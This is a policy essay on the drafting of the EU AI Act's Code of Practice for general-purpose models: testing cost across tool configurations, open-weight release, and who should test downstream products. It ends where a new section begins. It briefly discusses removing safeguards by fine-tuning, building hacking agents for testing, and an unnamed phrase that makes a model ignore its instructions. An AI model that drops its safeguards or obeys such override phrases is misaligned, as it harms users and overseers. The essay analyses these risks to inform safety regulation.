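Suppose a downstream provider can give a model any combination of ten optional tools, one of five scaffolds, and one of four memory settings, which determine how much the model retains from earlier sessions. Each tool is either present or absent, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of tools and 1,024 × 5 × 4 = 20,480 configurations in total. At an assumed price of 500 euros a test, testing every configuration for a single risk would cost a provider 10.24 million euros, and one more optional tool would double that cost.

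Five hundred euros would also be low for the kind of evaluation the drafts described. In the second draft, the drafters proposed that someone reproduce half of the evaluations for the highest risk tier, and that providers repeat all evaluations relevant to that tier every six months. In the third, they gave 20 business days as a sign that a team had had enough time for most risks and methods. A provider can run many quick automated tests, but it cannot give a team of specialists four weeks for each of thousands of configurations. Microsoft made the general complaint in April that the draft would use up "finite risk management resources", and a duty to test both widely and thoroughly would do so.

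No draft called for testing every configuration, and the drafters let providers reduce the work in several ways. Under the second draft, a provider could start with inexpensive methods such as literature reviews and public benchmarks, and could test less deeply if closely similar models had already shown what to expect. Models counted as similar for this purpose only if their scaffolding and deployment context also matched.

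A provider can also avoid most of the testing by starting with the strongest configurations. In the example, if an extra tool never makes the model less capable of causing harm, the version with all ten tools is at least as capable of harm as any version with fewer. The provider then needs to test only the 20 combinations of five scaffolds and four memory settings with all the tools switched on, which would cost 10,000 euros at the same assumed price. Even if experts had to run these tests at twenty times that price, the total would be 200,000 euros, about 2 percent of the original figure.

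For a model that is good at finding software flaws, the provider might build a hacking agent with every tool, remove the safeguards, and set it to break into a practice network. If the agent fails badly despite a serious effort to make it succeed, a coding assistant with two of the same tools is very unlikely to do better. The third draft moved toward this approach by telling testers to look for the upper limit of a model's capabilities (Measure II.4.6). Measure II.4.12 added a safety margin for abilities testers had failed to bring out and for improvements after release.

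The shortcut can underestimate what a model can do. Extra tools can distract a model, so a provider should also test some smaller selections. A customer may also have a specialised tool that the provider did not think of, such as a private database of software flaws, which could raise the true limit above the tested one. The provider therefore still has to foresee kinds of tools, but these are far fewer than products. A provider also learns much less from an upper limit about how a model tends to behave in ordinary use than about what it can do.

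Most importantly, testing the upper limit settles the matter only when the result is reassuring. If the fully equipped agent breaks into the network, the provider has to find out whether any product that people will really build is nearly as capable, which requires testing weaker configurations and some knowledge of the market.

The two sides were closer on this point than their language suggests. Microsoft accepted "model-level assessments focused on general risks and capabilities", and a hacking agent that the provider builds only for its own tests is not a product. Microsoft could therefore have accepted most tests of this kind without giving up its principle. The two sides still disagreed about models that show a dangerous ability under strong testing. Microsoft would have let providers choose whether to consider the systems around such a model, while the third draft required them to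 do so where necessary to assess the risk.

Industry's argument about uncertainty was stronger than its argument about numbers. The third draft did not define "reasonably foreseeable", and after an accident almost any product looks foreseeable. The Act allows fines on model providers of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A careful company might therefore test far more than the drafters intended, just to be able to defend itself later. Bitkom (2025) made a similar complaint about the final Code on the day it appeared. It welcomed a simpler text that kept closer to the Act, but asked for changes to testing duties that it called very extensive and vaguely worded. This uncertainty is a better reason to define the duty more precisely than to remove it. A definition could, for instance, specify how a provider may group products and sample from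 them.

### Whether the high-risk rules already cover the ground

Microsoft argued in both papers that the Act already deals with system-level risk through its rules on AI systems, especially those for high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system is normally high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, scoring creditworthiness, marking exams or certain police work. AI is also normally high-risk in products that already need an independent safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices and some machinery.

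The argument is sensible for these systems. The provider of a hiring tool must assess its risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and must arrange for human oversight. The provider knows what the tool is for and can test it on realistic job applications. Requiring the developer of the underlying model to repeat that work would add cost and probably little safety. Google made a related point about industries such as car manufacturing, pharmaceuticals and banking, which already have their own approval regimes.

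Most products are outside both groups, however. Neither the travel assistant nor an ordinary coding assistant is high-risk. Products outside the groups can still be harmful, because the Act sorts systems mainly by their intended use. The Code is concerned with what the most capable models make possible, and its third draft listed four risks that every Signatory must assess: attacks on computer systems; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Annex III has no general category for tools that find software flaws or answer questions about laboratory work.

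The overlap is greatest for manipulation. Annex III includes systems meant to influence elections, and Article 5 of the Act bans certain manipulative techniques, which Microsoft gave as one reason to drop manipulation from the compulsory list. The high-risk rules do little about the other three risks. A criminal who builds a hacking agent for private use will not carry out a safety assessment first. Even a conscientious maker of a high-risk product examines only that product, and has no reason to ask what the same model could do if someone else gave it different tools.

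Changes to the timetable have also weakened the argument. When Microsoft wrote its papers, the rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, one year after the duties on models, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027. In 2026, the Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market before the new dates will be exempt unless their providers later change the design significantly.

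The duties on new models have applied since August 2025, but the high-risk rules for the listed uses do not apply until December 2027, so the gap between them has grown from 12 months to 28. Until then, a model provider that leaves the risks of a hiring tool to the high-risk rules is relying on duties that its customer does not yet have.

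## The objection from open release

Open-source developers and their supporters argued that anyone who publishes a model for download could not comply with parts of the Code. These developers usually have no contract with their users, cannot see what they build and cannot take the model back. The objection was right about the second draft's licence clause, but it is much weaker against testing before release, because a provider that cannot correct mistakes later has more reason to look for them beforehand.

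### What a provider gives up by publishing a model

A developer that runs its model on its own computers and sells access over the internet may notice unusual requests if a customer builds a hacking agent on the model. It can then close the account or add a filter. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights (its parameters), the same person can run the agent on a rented machine without contacting the developer. The developer then doesn't know who the person is, has no record of use and can't cut off access. The person can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing harmful requests.

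The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* recognised this difference. Its principles stated that commitments might have to reflect the "different tools providers have available" where weights are freely released. Under Measure 13.1, Signatories would have to plan how to take a dangerous model out of use, but only "where not openly released".

Some open-weight developers also run a chatbot or sell hosted access, so they can see some of the ways people use their model. But this teaches them little about people who download the model to avoid being watched.

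### No exemption for the most capable open models

An open-weight model is one that people can download. To be open-source, it also needs a licence that lets users freely access, use, modify and redistribute it, as Recital 102 of the AI Act describes. Osborne (2025), in the Linux Foundation Europe guide *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, explains that providers of ordinary open-source models do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for downstream providers. Providers based outside the EU also do not need a representative there. A provider that charges for its model loses these exemptions.

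The AI Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk. The provider of an open model with systemic risk has the same four duties under Article 55 as the provider of a closed one.

Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023), signed by eight organisations including GitHub and Hugging Face, asked the European Parliament's negotiators to extend the open-source exemption to general-purpose systems unless someone used them commercially or in high-risk settings. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act might treat upstream projects like "commercial products or deployed AI systems". The legislators granted only part of what the groups wanted. Providers of the most capable open models already had duties under the Act when drafting of the Code began, and the remaining dispute was over how they could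 carry them out.

### The licence clause and open licences

Under Measure 10.5 of the second draft, a Signatory that only published or licensed its model would have had to enforce licence terms requiring each licensee to test the model. Several model providers criticised this rule in a joint paper in the German lobby register, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. They called it burdensome and impractical even between businesses, and wrote that for open-source releases it "contradicts open-source principles and would be impossible to comply with".

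The point about principles is largely correct. Standard open licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 mainly require users to keep copyright and licence notices, and neither requires testing. To require it, a provider would have had to write a new licence, which would probably not have counted as open-source. Recital 102 accepts licences that require users to credit the original provider and pass the model on under comparable terms. A duty to run rigorous evaluations is neither of these, and users who must first run them can hardly use the model "freely".

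The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, made a related argument about acceptable-use policies, the lists of forbidden uses that earlier drafts had made compulsory. In *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules*, it objected that such lists break rule 6 of its definition, which forbids discrimination against "fields of endeavor". The rule applies less well to a testing duty, because requiring every user to test would not close any field to anyone. A licence that required tests only for certain uses, such as security work, would come much closer to breaking it.

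Losing open-source status would have changed little for the provider under the Act, because the open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. It would have affected the people building on the model more. A programmer who wanted to publish an open-source tool containing the model would have had to pass the testing condition on to every later user.

The practical objection, that a testing condition would be hard to enforce, is stronger. The Open Source Initiative pointed out that downstream users can remove or ignore a use restriction, and the same is true of a testing condition. A provider can sue a known company, but not an anonymous person who may have copied the model from someone else. The travel company from the earlier example would probably have read the licence and paid for tests of a harmless booking assistant, while the criminal with the hacking agent would have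 done neither. A rule meant to reduce large-scale risks would therefore have imposed most of its costs on the users who posed the least risk.

"Impossible" is nevertheless too strong for open-weight models in general. Meta's licence for its Llama models required companies with very large numbers of users to ask for a separate licence, and established companies have good reason to respect such terms. Meta released Llama widely even though the Open Source Initiative does not regard it as open source. A provider willing to give up the open-source label could have added a testing condition to its licence, which at least its law-abiding corporate users would have followed.

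The clause would also have affected few of the best-known open-weight developers. It covered only Signatories that did not use the model in any AI system themselves, and Meta and Mistral both had their own chatbots. Measure 10.12 was more likely to affect them, because it called for licence agreements on sharing evidence wherever other forms of monitoring gave the provider too little information.

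The providers' *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* also complained that the commitment on security did not suit open source, and asked the drafters to delete the measures on protecting stored weights. This complaint was mistaken, because under Measure 12.6 of the same draft, those duties ended once a provider openly released the weights. Until then, an open-weight developer has the same reason as any other to prevent theft, since it may still decide not to publish.

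The third draft dropped the testing duty on licensees and made acceptable-use policies optional. According to Osborne, a provider could now answer the question about its policy with "none exists". The Open Source Initiative credits the change to acceptable-use policies to a letter that it and like-minded organisations sent to the chairs. This is plausible, but the Initiative's account does not mention Measure 10.5, and the drafters never gave open licences as their reason for dropping the testing duty.

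The final Code's copyright chapter contains an example of a milder rule. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, open-source developers must state in the model's documentation that users may not use the model to infringe copyright, "without prejudice to" the open licence. Developers therefore have to warn users about the restriction without having to make it legally binding on them.

### The cost of assessing uncertain risks

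Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing models, supported testing models as parts of systems. Its *EU AI Act* (2024), which commented on the first draft, listed the provision on such testing among those that should come before any list of risks. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) called the third draft's guidance on such testing "helpful".

Hugging Face opposed the list of risks that every Signatory had to assess. It accepted the inclusion of attacks on computer systems, for which testers had concrete scenarios and could share the cost of tests. For the other three risks (weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control), it saw no established scientific method and so no way for a provider to prove that it had been careful. A large company could still produce an internal study on roughly the right subject, but Hugging Face called the task an "impossible challenge" for small open developers,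 which depend on shared, published methods. It also regretted that the third draft discouraged companies from sharing their evaluations, although the second draft had encouraged it.

The civil society group CDT Europe had gone further in its *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024). It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models posed a "significant marginal risk" in cyberattacks or weapons, meaning danger beyond what existing technology already makes possible. It feared that small companies and open-source projects would spend their limited resources on speculative harms and neglect discrimination, for which the evidence was much better.

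These judgments concerned the models of 2024 and early 2025, and a provider cannot rely on them for a more capable model it has not yet tested. The final Code applies the precautionary principle where scientific data does not yet allow a complete assessment. Hugging Face's point about cost is stronger. If only large companies can afford a convincing test, a strict testing rule favours them even when it is the right rule for safety. Shared public tests would reduce that advantage.

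### Why irreversible release calls for more testing

The reply to the open-source objection is that testing before release matters more when nobody can undo the release. The clearest basis for this reply in the drafting record is the final Code. Samwald and colleagues do not state it as a general principle, but several of their rules depend on it. Under Measure 4.2, a provider facing an unacceptable risk must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Once other people have downloaded the model, withdrawal removes only the provider's own download page. Measure 5.1 accordingly suggests releasing a model in stages, for example by "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially".

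The expected harm from a missed danger is *p* × *h* × *T*, where *p* is the probability that testers have missed it, *h* is the harm it causes per day, and *T* is the number of days until someone stops it. Suppose the provider of a hosted model would withdraw it after 30 days, while copies of an open-weight model would stay useful to attackers for two years (730 days). With the same *p* and *h*, the expected harm is about 24 times as high for the open-weight model. A test that halves *p* therefore prevents about 24 times as much expected harm when the model is open-weight.

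The result depends on *h* being the harm that this release adds. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, *h* may be close to zero, and a long *T* hardly matters. This is CDT Europe's idea of marginal risk. The final Code applies the same reasoning to security, where a provider need not guard a model that is less capable than one whose parameters are already public.

The irreversibility argument supports testing a model without safeguards and with tools connected, because anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards and connect it to any tool. The provider does not have to predict which company might build a hacking agent, because it can assume that somebody will try. The argument does not justify the licence clause, under which the tests would have come after release. It also does not make ordinary products easier to foresee, so for these the provider has to study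 what people build with similar models.

### Open-weight models in the final Code

The final Code adjusts its general duties to how a provider releases its model, rather than setting separate rules for open-weight models. Under Measure 5.1, safety mitigations must take account of the release strategy and be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning.

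This rules out some of the easiest options. A filter on the provider's servers has no effect on a downloaded copy, and a user with the weights may be able to train the model to stop refusing. Removing dangerous material from the training data is likely to last longer, since an attacker would have to find that material and train the model on it. If no mitigation is robust enough and the risk is unacceptable, the provider is not allowed to publish the weights.

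Monitoring is more flexible, because Measure 3.5 lists examples that need no contract with users, such as searching software repositories, known malware and public forums, or supporting outside research. The list does not include enforcing licences. The measure also requires providers to give independent evaluators free access to the model, which an open-weight provider can do partly by publishing it. Outsiders can then study the model without asking permission, an advantage that Hugging Face stressed. But a provider that finds a problem through monitoring still cannot change the copies that others have downloaded.

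Security duties apply until the provider makes the parameters public or securely deletes them. The risk assessment does not end there.

### How many open-weight providers the rules catch

Few open-weight developers fell under these rules at first. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* cites an August 2024 count of eight models, from seven developers, above the threshold of 10^25 operations. Meta and NVIDIA had published their models' weights, and Mistral had published the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research use. By February 2025 the count had risen to 25 models, according to Osborne, though this includes closed models. The drafters expected the rules to affect 5 to 15 companies. Hugging Face doubted this estimate because small teams were increasingly reaching top performance by building on other people's open work.

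The number in late 2026 is less certain but probably higher, though computing power is an imperfect guide. Engineers often estimate training compute as six operations for each parameter and each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. If the model used only 40 billion of its parameters for each token, as many newer designs do, the total would be 3.6 × 10^24, about a third of the threshold. A strong open-weight model can therefore fall outside the automatic presumption, although the Commission can still classify it based on its capabilities.

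Open-weight developers have also responded differently to the Code, which Mistral signed and Meta did not. In November 2025, Mistral joined Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), an open letter supporting open-source AI. Mistral evidently considers the Code's final text compatible with open release.

A rule that discouraged open release would hurt downstream companies, which can run and adapt an open-weight model on their own computers. But a company that has built a product on such a model may need a long time to replace it. If so, a provider that discovers a danger after release cannot count on even cooperative companies to stop using the model quickly.

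## The case that providers are best placed to test downstream uses

Civil society groups, safety researchers and some small software firms argued that the company that develops a model should do most of the testing. That company has the deepest access to the model, and a flaw it misses can reach every product built on it. One thorough test also costs less than thousands of repeated ones, which small customers could not run themselves. These arguments are strong for tests of what a model can do, but weaker when the result depends on a customer's own setting. Few of these groups asked providers to test integrations.

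### Engines and cars

When the third draft of the Code appeared, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, made the case by describing models as the engines of countless applications. She said that regulators set safety standards for car engines "rather than individually certifying each vehicle model built with that engine", and that the Code would give similar assurance about models.

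Part of the comparison works well. An engine maker can run an engine on a test bench under harsher conditions than most drivers will meet, and every carmaker that buys the engine benefits from the result. A provider that tests a model with strong tools and no safeguards does much the same. The engine maker needs to know roughly what kinds of vehicle the engine will power, though not every car, because a delivery van strains it differently from a small car.

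But Marcus was wrong about how the EU regulates cars. A carmaker normally needs approval for each type of vehicle as a whole before selling it, and the approval covers matters such as braking and crash protection, which a bench test of the engine cannot assess. Engine makers do not test every car that contains their engine. The EU's system therefore fits Microsoft's position fairly well, since the supplier tests the component and the company that assembles the product is responsible for it.

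Two differences between cars and AI weaken that reply. First, most AI products don't go through anything like vehicle approval, because the Act requires an assessment before sale only for high-risk systems. Second, a model connected to tools and scaffolding can do things it could not do alone, whereas an engine does not become more powerful in a different car. Testing the model alone would miss those abilities. The comparison is best read as support for testing models with realistic tools and scaffolding, which is close to what the third draft required.

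Marcus herself used the comparison only to defend having duties on models at all. She also welcomed the third draft's rules on independent assessment and on sharing information before release.

### Access to the model

A customer that uses a model over the internet sees only its inputs and outputs. If the customer asks the model to break into a practice network and the model refuses, the customer learns almost nothing about whether the model could have done it. The provider can run a version that it has not trained to refuse, switch off the filters, examine the model's internal calculations, and fine-tune the model to see what a determined attacker might get it to do. It also has the computing power and specialists needed for these tests.

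The providers' own demands strengthen this argument. Their *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* objected to giving outside evaluators "grey-box and white-box access", meaning a partial or full view of a model's internals. They called this a "red line" and wanted to limit outsiders to the interface that ordinary customers use. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft likewise opposed "non-restrictive" access, preferring outside research, private reporting of flaws to the company, and rewards for finding them.

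The providers had serious reasons to limit access to their models, since wider access makes a model easier to steal and exposes trade secrets. But a company that denies everyone else access is the only one able to measure what its model can do, so it cannot easily argue that its customers should do this testing.

But providers partly decide who else has access to their models, so the argument from access can also support testing by independent experts. On 25 June 2025, more than 40 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to the President of the Commission to ask for mandatory third-party testing. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* quotes their warning that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing". If they were right, the company best equipped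 to test a model may also have commercial reasons to test it less. According to CSIS, groups concerned with long-term risks and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wanted mandatory outside assessment before release.

Industry's best answer is that customers know things that providers don't. The *Position Paper* pointed out that developers often cannot see their business customers' data, and proposed that providers offer scanning tools for customers to run themselves. A provider may know its model thoroughly and still not know which database a customer has connected to it, or whether an employee checks the output before anyone acts on it. The drafters left human-rights risks mainly to downstream providers for a similar reason. According to Gilbert + Tobin, they explained that many uses lie beyond developers' direct knowledge.

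The access argument therefore justifies making the provider responsible for testing a model's abilities, preferably with outsiders involved. It gives much less reason to think the provider can judge a hospital's or bank's finished system. The argument is also weaker for open-weight models, because a skilled customer can remove the safeguards itself, though such a customer will seldom have the provider's training records or budget.

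### One flaw in many products

ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, warned in its comments on the first draft that large models could become "singular points of failure", spreading security risks and discrimination to "countless downstream AI applications" (ALLAI, 2024). It asked the drafters to treat the dependence of many products on a few models as a source of systemic risk. It also opposed lighter testing rules for small model developers, arguing that risks could then spread unchecked.

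Dependence on a single model makes it more likely that a flaw will affect every product at once. Suppose 1,000 products each run on a different model, and each model independently has a 1 percent chance of a certain serious flaw. On average 10 products will have the flaw, and usually between about 4 and 16 will. Now suppose all 1,000 products run on the same model. The average is still 10, but there is a 99 percent chance that no product has the flaw and a 1 percent chance that all of them do.

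Sharing a model thus makes products fail together, though it does not by itself increase the expected number of flawed products. The Act's definition of systemic risk is about harm that can spread at scale. Sharing also makes testing the model much more valuable, because finding the flaw once protects 1,000 products. If the model is hosted, the provider can often fix the flaw once for every product, while a downstream provider can protect only its own.

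Providers answered that the harm a flaw causes depends on the product. They asked the drafters to drop large-scale discrimination from the list of systemic risks because it was "heavily influenced by system-level deployment decisions" and especially hard to measure in the model alone. The third draft then made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional, despite protests such as 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025).

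The providers had a point that applies beyond discrimination. Suppose a certain phrase makes a model ignore its instructions. Someone might use it to get a rude poem from the travel assistant, or to take control of a company's servers through an agent that manages them. The provider should look for such phrases because every product built on the model shares the weakness, but it has to know that products like the server agent exist to decide how urgent the problem is. Testing the shared model will not find flaws in what the customer adds, such as a badly secured connection to a database.

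### What testing costs, and who pays

Small firms had raised the question of cost before anyone began drafting the Code. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies, wrote *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* during the negotiations on the AI Act. The Alliance pointed out that only a handful of companies could develop the most advanced models, while potentially hundreds of smaller ones would build businesses on them. It argued that checking a model before its provider sold it would therefore reduce compliance costs for all its customers.

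Whether this is true depends on how much of the customers' work the provider's test replaces. Let *U* be the cost of the provider's test and *n* the number of products built on the model. Let *D* be what each downstream provider would otherwise spend on a test, and *r* the part of that sum that it must still spend after the provider's test. Testing by the provider is cheaper overall if

*U* < *n* × (*D* − *r*).

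Suppose that *U* is 200,000 euros and *D* is 10,000. If the provider's test completely replaces the customers' tests, *r* is zero and the test is worthwhile with more than 20 products. If it saves each customer only a tenth of the work, *r* is 9,000 and the test is worthwhile only with more than 200. If customers can't use the results at all, *r* equals *D* and the test isn't worthwhile for any number of products.

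If a provider tests a model's hacking ability at full strength and the result is reassuring, that test would replace most of the testing customers might do, which is a large saving. Testing a hiring tool for fairness would save less, because the result depends heavily on the employer's instructions and on who applies, so the customer would still have to do most of the work. The cost argument is therefore strongest for the risks that the Code treats as compulsory, except probably manipulation, which depends more on how a product addresses its users.

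A test can reduce costs for the market as a whole and still burden the company that runs it. CCIA Europe (2025), a trade association for technology companies, complained that even the final Code put "a disproportionate burden on AI providers" and left Signatories worse off than companies that did not sign. By contrast, the Ada Lovelace Institute, assessing the third draft, considered the costs of testing, monitoring and transparency only a small fraction of what a provider spends on computing power to train such a model.

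The Institute gave no figures, but a rough estimate supports its position. Assume that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs two euros an hour to rent. A training run at the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations would then need about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about 14 million euros. Spending 200,000 euros on each of the third draft's four compulsory risks would add about 6 percent to that cost, and a smaller share for a larger model. Testing every configuration in the earlier example for all four risks would cost nearly three times as much as the training. The burden is therefore modest as long as a provider may choose its tests well and does not have to test everything.

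Testing requires qualified testers, who are scarce, as well as money. In their paper, the providers complained that repeating evaluations every six months would take safety staff away from more useful work, and proposed repeating them after material changes instead. That timing is a reasonable request, and a provider could accept a duty to consider integrations on the same terms.

Some supporters of the Code distrusted industry's estimates. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Paul Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Amin Oueslati, of the AI governance think tank The Future Society, describe a habit of complaining first and complying later. They recall that Google once said it could not handle requests to erase personal information but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year, and that carmakers made similar complaints about emission limits before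 meeting them. This history is a reason to discount industry's warnings somewhat, but it cannot show that any particular rule is workable.

### What small firms can test, and what they are told

The Alliance also thought that small firms could not do some of the work however much they spent, such as examining the data behind a model they had bought or guaranteeing that its provider had managed risks properly. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, made a similar argument about the AI Act. It wrote that downstream companies "lack the resources, access, and ability to mitigate all risks", and that developers should not be able to pass on their responsibility with a standard disclaimer.

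The argument is especially convincing for systemic risks. To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a company needs biologists, security experts and a safe way to handle the results. The travel company has no reason to employ such experts. ACT | The App Association, which represents app developers, called the standard of scientific rigour in the Code's third draft "a formidable bar, even for large tech players". ACT was worried about small companies that develop models, but a company that only uses a model is usually even less able to meet such a standard.

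The third draft no longer required any customers to run such tests, but it gave them little information. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers* states their complaint most fully. The institute, a German non-profit that trains start-ups, small firms and public bodies, noted that European companies depend on mostly foreign providers and have little bargaining power. Under the third draft, these companies would not be told about a model's architecture or how its provider managed data. The institute feared that makers of high-risk systems would be unable to meet their own duties without this information.

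The institute objected even more strongly to providers sending their risk documentation only to the AI Office. Customers would not see the provider's decisions, which could create uncertainty and discourage them from using the models. This weakens the claim that one test by the provider can serve everyone. If a provider has tested its model only with simple tools, a customer that connects much stronger ones needs to know that the results may not apply to its product.

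In a joint letter with other civil society groups, CDT (2025) warned that providers could refuse to tell downstream developers about optional risks they had chosen not to assess. Hugging Face regretted that the third draft no longer required certain providers to tell customers what the training data contained. Customers need this information to check for contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data and inflate its score.

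Industry's answer is weakest here. In the *Position Paper*, the providers argued that test results may contain trade secrets, and suggested replacing a description of all tests with "a general statement explaining any testing carried out". They also wanted to delete a duty to share testing tools and good practices. Some secrecy is justified, because detailed results on weapons could help people who intend harm. But customers cannot take responsibility for their systems, as industry wanted them to, if they receive neither the results nor the tools.

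A provider could meet much of the need without revealing anything dangerous by stating which tools, scaffolding and safeguards it used in its tests. A customer could then check whether its product falls within those conditions. The final Code partly provides for this. Henry Papadatos notes in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that Signatories must publish summaries of their Model Reports, but only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

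Small firms can also contribute information about how they use a model. The travel company can explain in a single email that its assistant can only look up and change bookings. A small security firm knows that it has given a model access to its clients' networks, which the provider may not know. Neither firm could run a rigorous test for systemic risk, but both could answer a provider's questions, and the third draft's rule on cooperation relied on such answers.

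### Who asked for tests of integrations

Many of the groups on this side wanted strong duties on models but did not address testing of integrations. The signatories of the June 2025 letter asked for third-party testing, regular updates to the Code, and more staff for the AI Office, according to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*. ALLAI wanted the rules for models to match the duties for high-risk systems, so that downstream providers could comply more easily. The appliedAI Institute asked for information. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* (December 2023), the European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted the largest providers to undergo an independent assessment, but its president said that regulators should otherwise concentrate on applications.

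Safety researchers who praised the final Code mostly praised other parts of it. Papadatos welcomed its requirement that providers consider a model's access to tools as a source of risk, but did not discuss who should test customers' products. Campos (2025) said in *The EU Code of Practice* that the Code had largely improved on the risk management framework published by his organisation, SaferAI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's chairs, and Stuart Russell signed another open letter urging the Commission to make full use of its enforcement powers, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia.

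The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, part of a professional computing society, took a position closer to Microsoft's. In its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), the committee complained that much of the first draft depended on how others would deploy a model. It recommended limiting the Code to the development and release of models. It admitted that these might be hard to separate from deployment, and suggested as an alternative that the Code cover deployment explicitly and that more deployers join the working groups.

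Downstream companies also disagreed among themselves. EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), a statement by ten associations whose members range from model developers to users of AI systems, called for a much simpler Code and criticised the third draft's "ambiguous impact on downstream providers", but did not say whether providers should test more or less on their customers' behalf. ACT | The App Association left the question about models as parts of systems blank in its response to the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Elsewhere in the response, it asked the drafters to include only foreseeable risks related to a model's intended uses, a narrower standard than the third draft later adopted.

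Hugging Face gave the clearest support for testing models as parts of systems. The most ambitious request came from a participant in two working groups who was concerned with disability and public services. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* calls for tests in different deployment settings, including places with poor internet connections, and for simulated hospitals, special-education classrooms and city transport systems for trying out models. It does not specify who should build or pay for these simulations. A provider could hardly build a realistic hospital simulation alone, because the hospital has the necessary records, equipment and staff.

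## Whether some risks can be judged only in the finished product

How many products a provider had to foresee also depended on which risks it had to assess. The third draft's rule on integrations applied only as far as needed to assess a systemic risk. If large-scale discrimination was on the compulsory list, a provider had to consider hiring tools, because employers might use them to reject thousands of applicants unfairly. Otherwise, it could usually leave hiring tools to the companies that make them. Providers asked the drafters to take both discrimination and manipulation off the list because both risks depend heavily on the product. The drafters removed only discrimination.

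### How the list changed

Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the six types of systemic risk named in the first draft: attacks on computer systems, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and "large-scale illegal discrimination". A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice* explains that signatories had to base their risk assessment on this list. The second draft reduced the list to five by merging automated research into loss of control.

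| Text | Large-scale discrimination | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Second draft | Compulsory, if illegal and not intentional misuse | Compulsory |
| Third draft | Optional, as an example of a risk to fundamental rights | Compulsory |
| Final Code | An example that Signatories must draw on when they look for further risks | One of four specified risks |

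CDT Europe had complained that the first draft's list put discrimination last and defined it too narrowly. It said the term "large-scale" might lead providers to neglect small minorities, and "illegal" would tie the tests to anti-discrimination law whose application to AI was still unclear. The group proposed covering bias in any decision with serious consequences for a person.

### Risks that a provider can assess

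The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the criteria for choosing the compulsory risks. One was that a risk be "assessable at the level of model providers", meaning that methods for assessing it existed or could reasonably be developed, and that a provider could use them to reach a meaningful result. The provider did not also have to be able to reduce the risk, and the drafters accepted that in some cases it might not be able to.

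The drafters used this criterion to draw up the list, so they must have believed in December 2024 that providers could assess discrimination, even though both of their examples were about products. One was the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions, and the other was a model passing discriminatory patterns on to many downstream systems. The definition traced the harm to "model propensities" (a model's tendencies, as distinct from its abilities), which providers can test for.

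The drafters removed the criterion from the third draft, along with their other practical considerations, which they said might change over time and depend on a Signatory's circumstances. So when they took discrimination off the list, they did not say it had failed the criterion. Microsoft still relied on the idea a month later, when it argued that every compulsory risk should be "assessable at model level".

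### Why the drafters removed discrimination

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives two reasons for leaving some risks off its list, in a note beside it. The drafters had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, those of the most advanced models. They also considered some of the omitted risks serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and two laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

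Gilbert + Tobin report the explanation that developers have no direct knowledge of many downstream uses. The joint letter from 5Rights Foundation and other groups recounts a similar explanation, that these risks arise more clearly at system level. It also quotes the chairs' aim, stated in their explainer on the draft, of making compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already had. The groups replied that all but one of those frameworks made no meaningful attempt to address human rights.

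The argument from direct knowledge is weak for hiring tools. Measure II.4.7 of the same draft required providers to take reasonably foreseeable integrations into account, whether or not they knew of a particular customer. Hiring is among the easiest uses to foresee, since the Act lists it as high-risk. A provider may not know how a given employer sets up its tool, but it can foresee that employers will use models to read CVs.

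### The objection from CDT and the Act's negotiators

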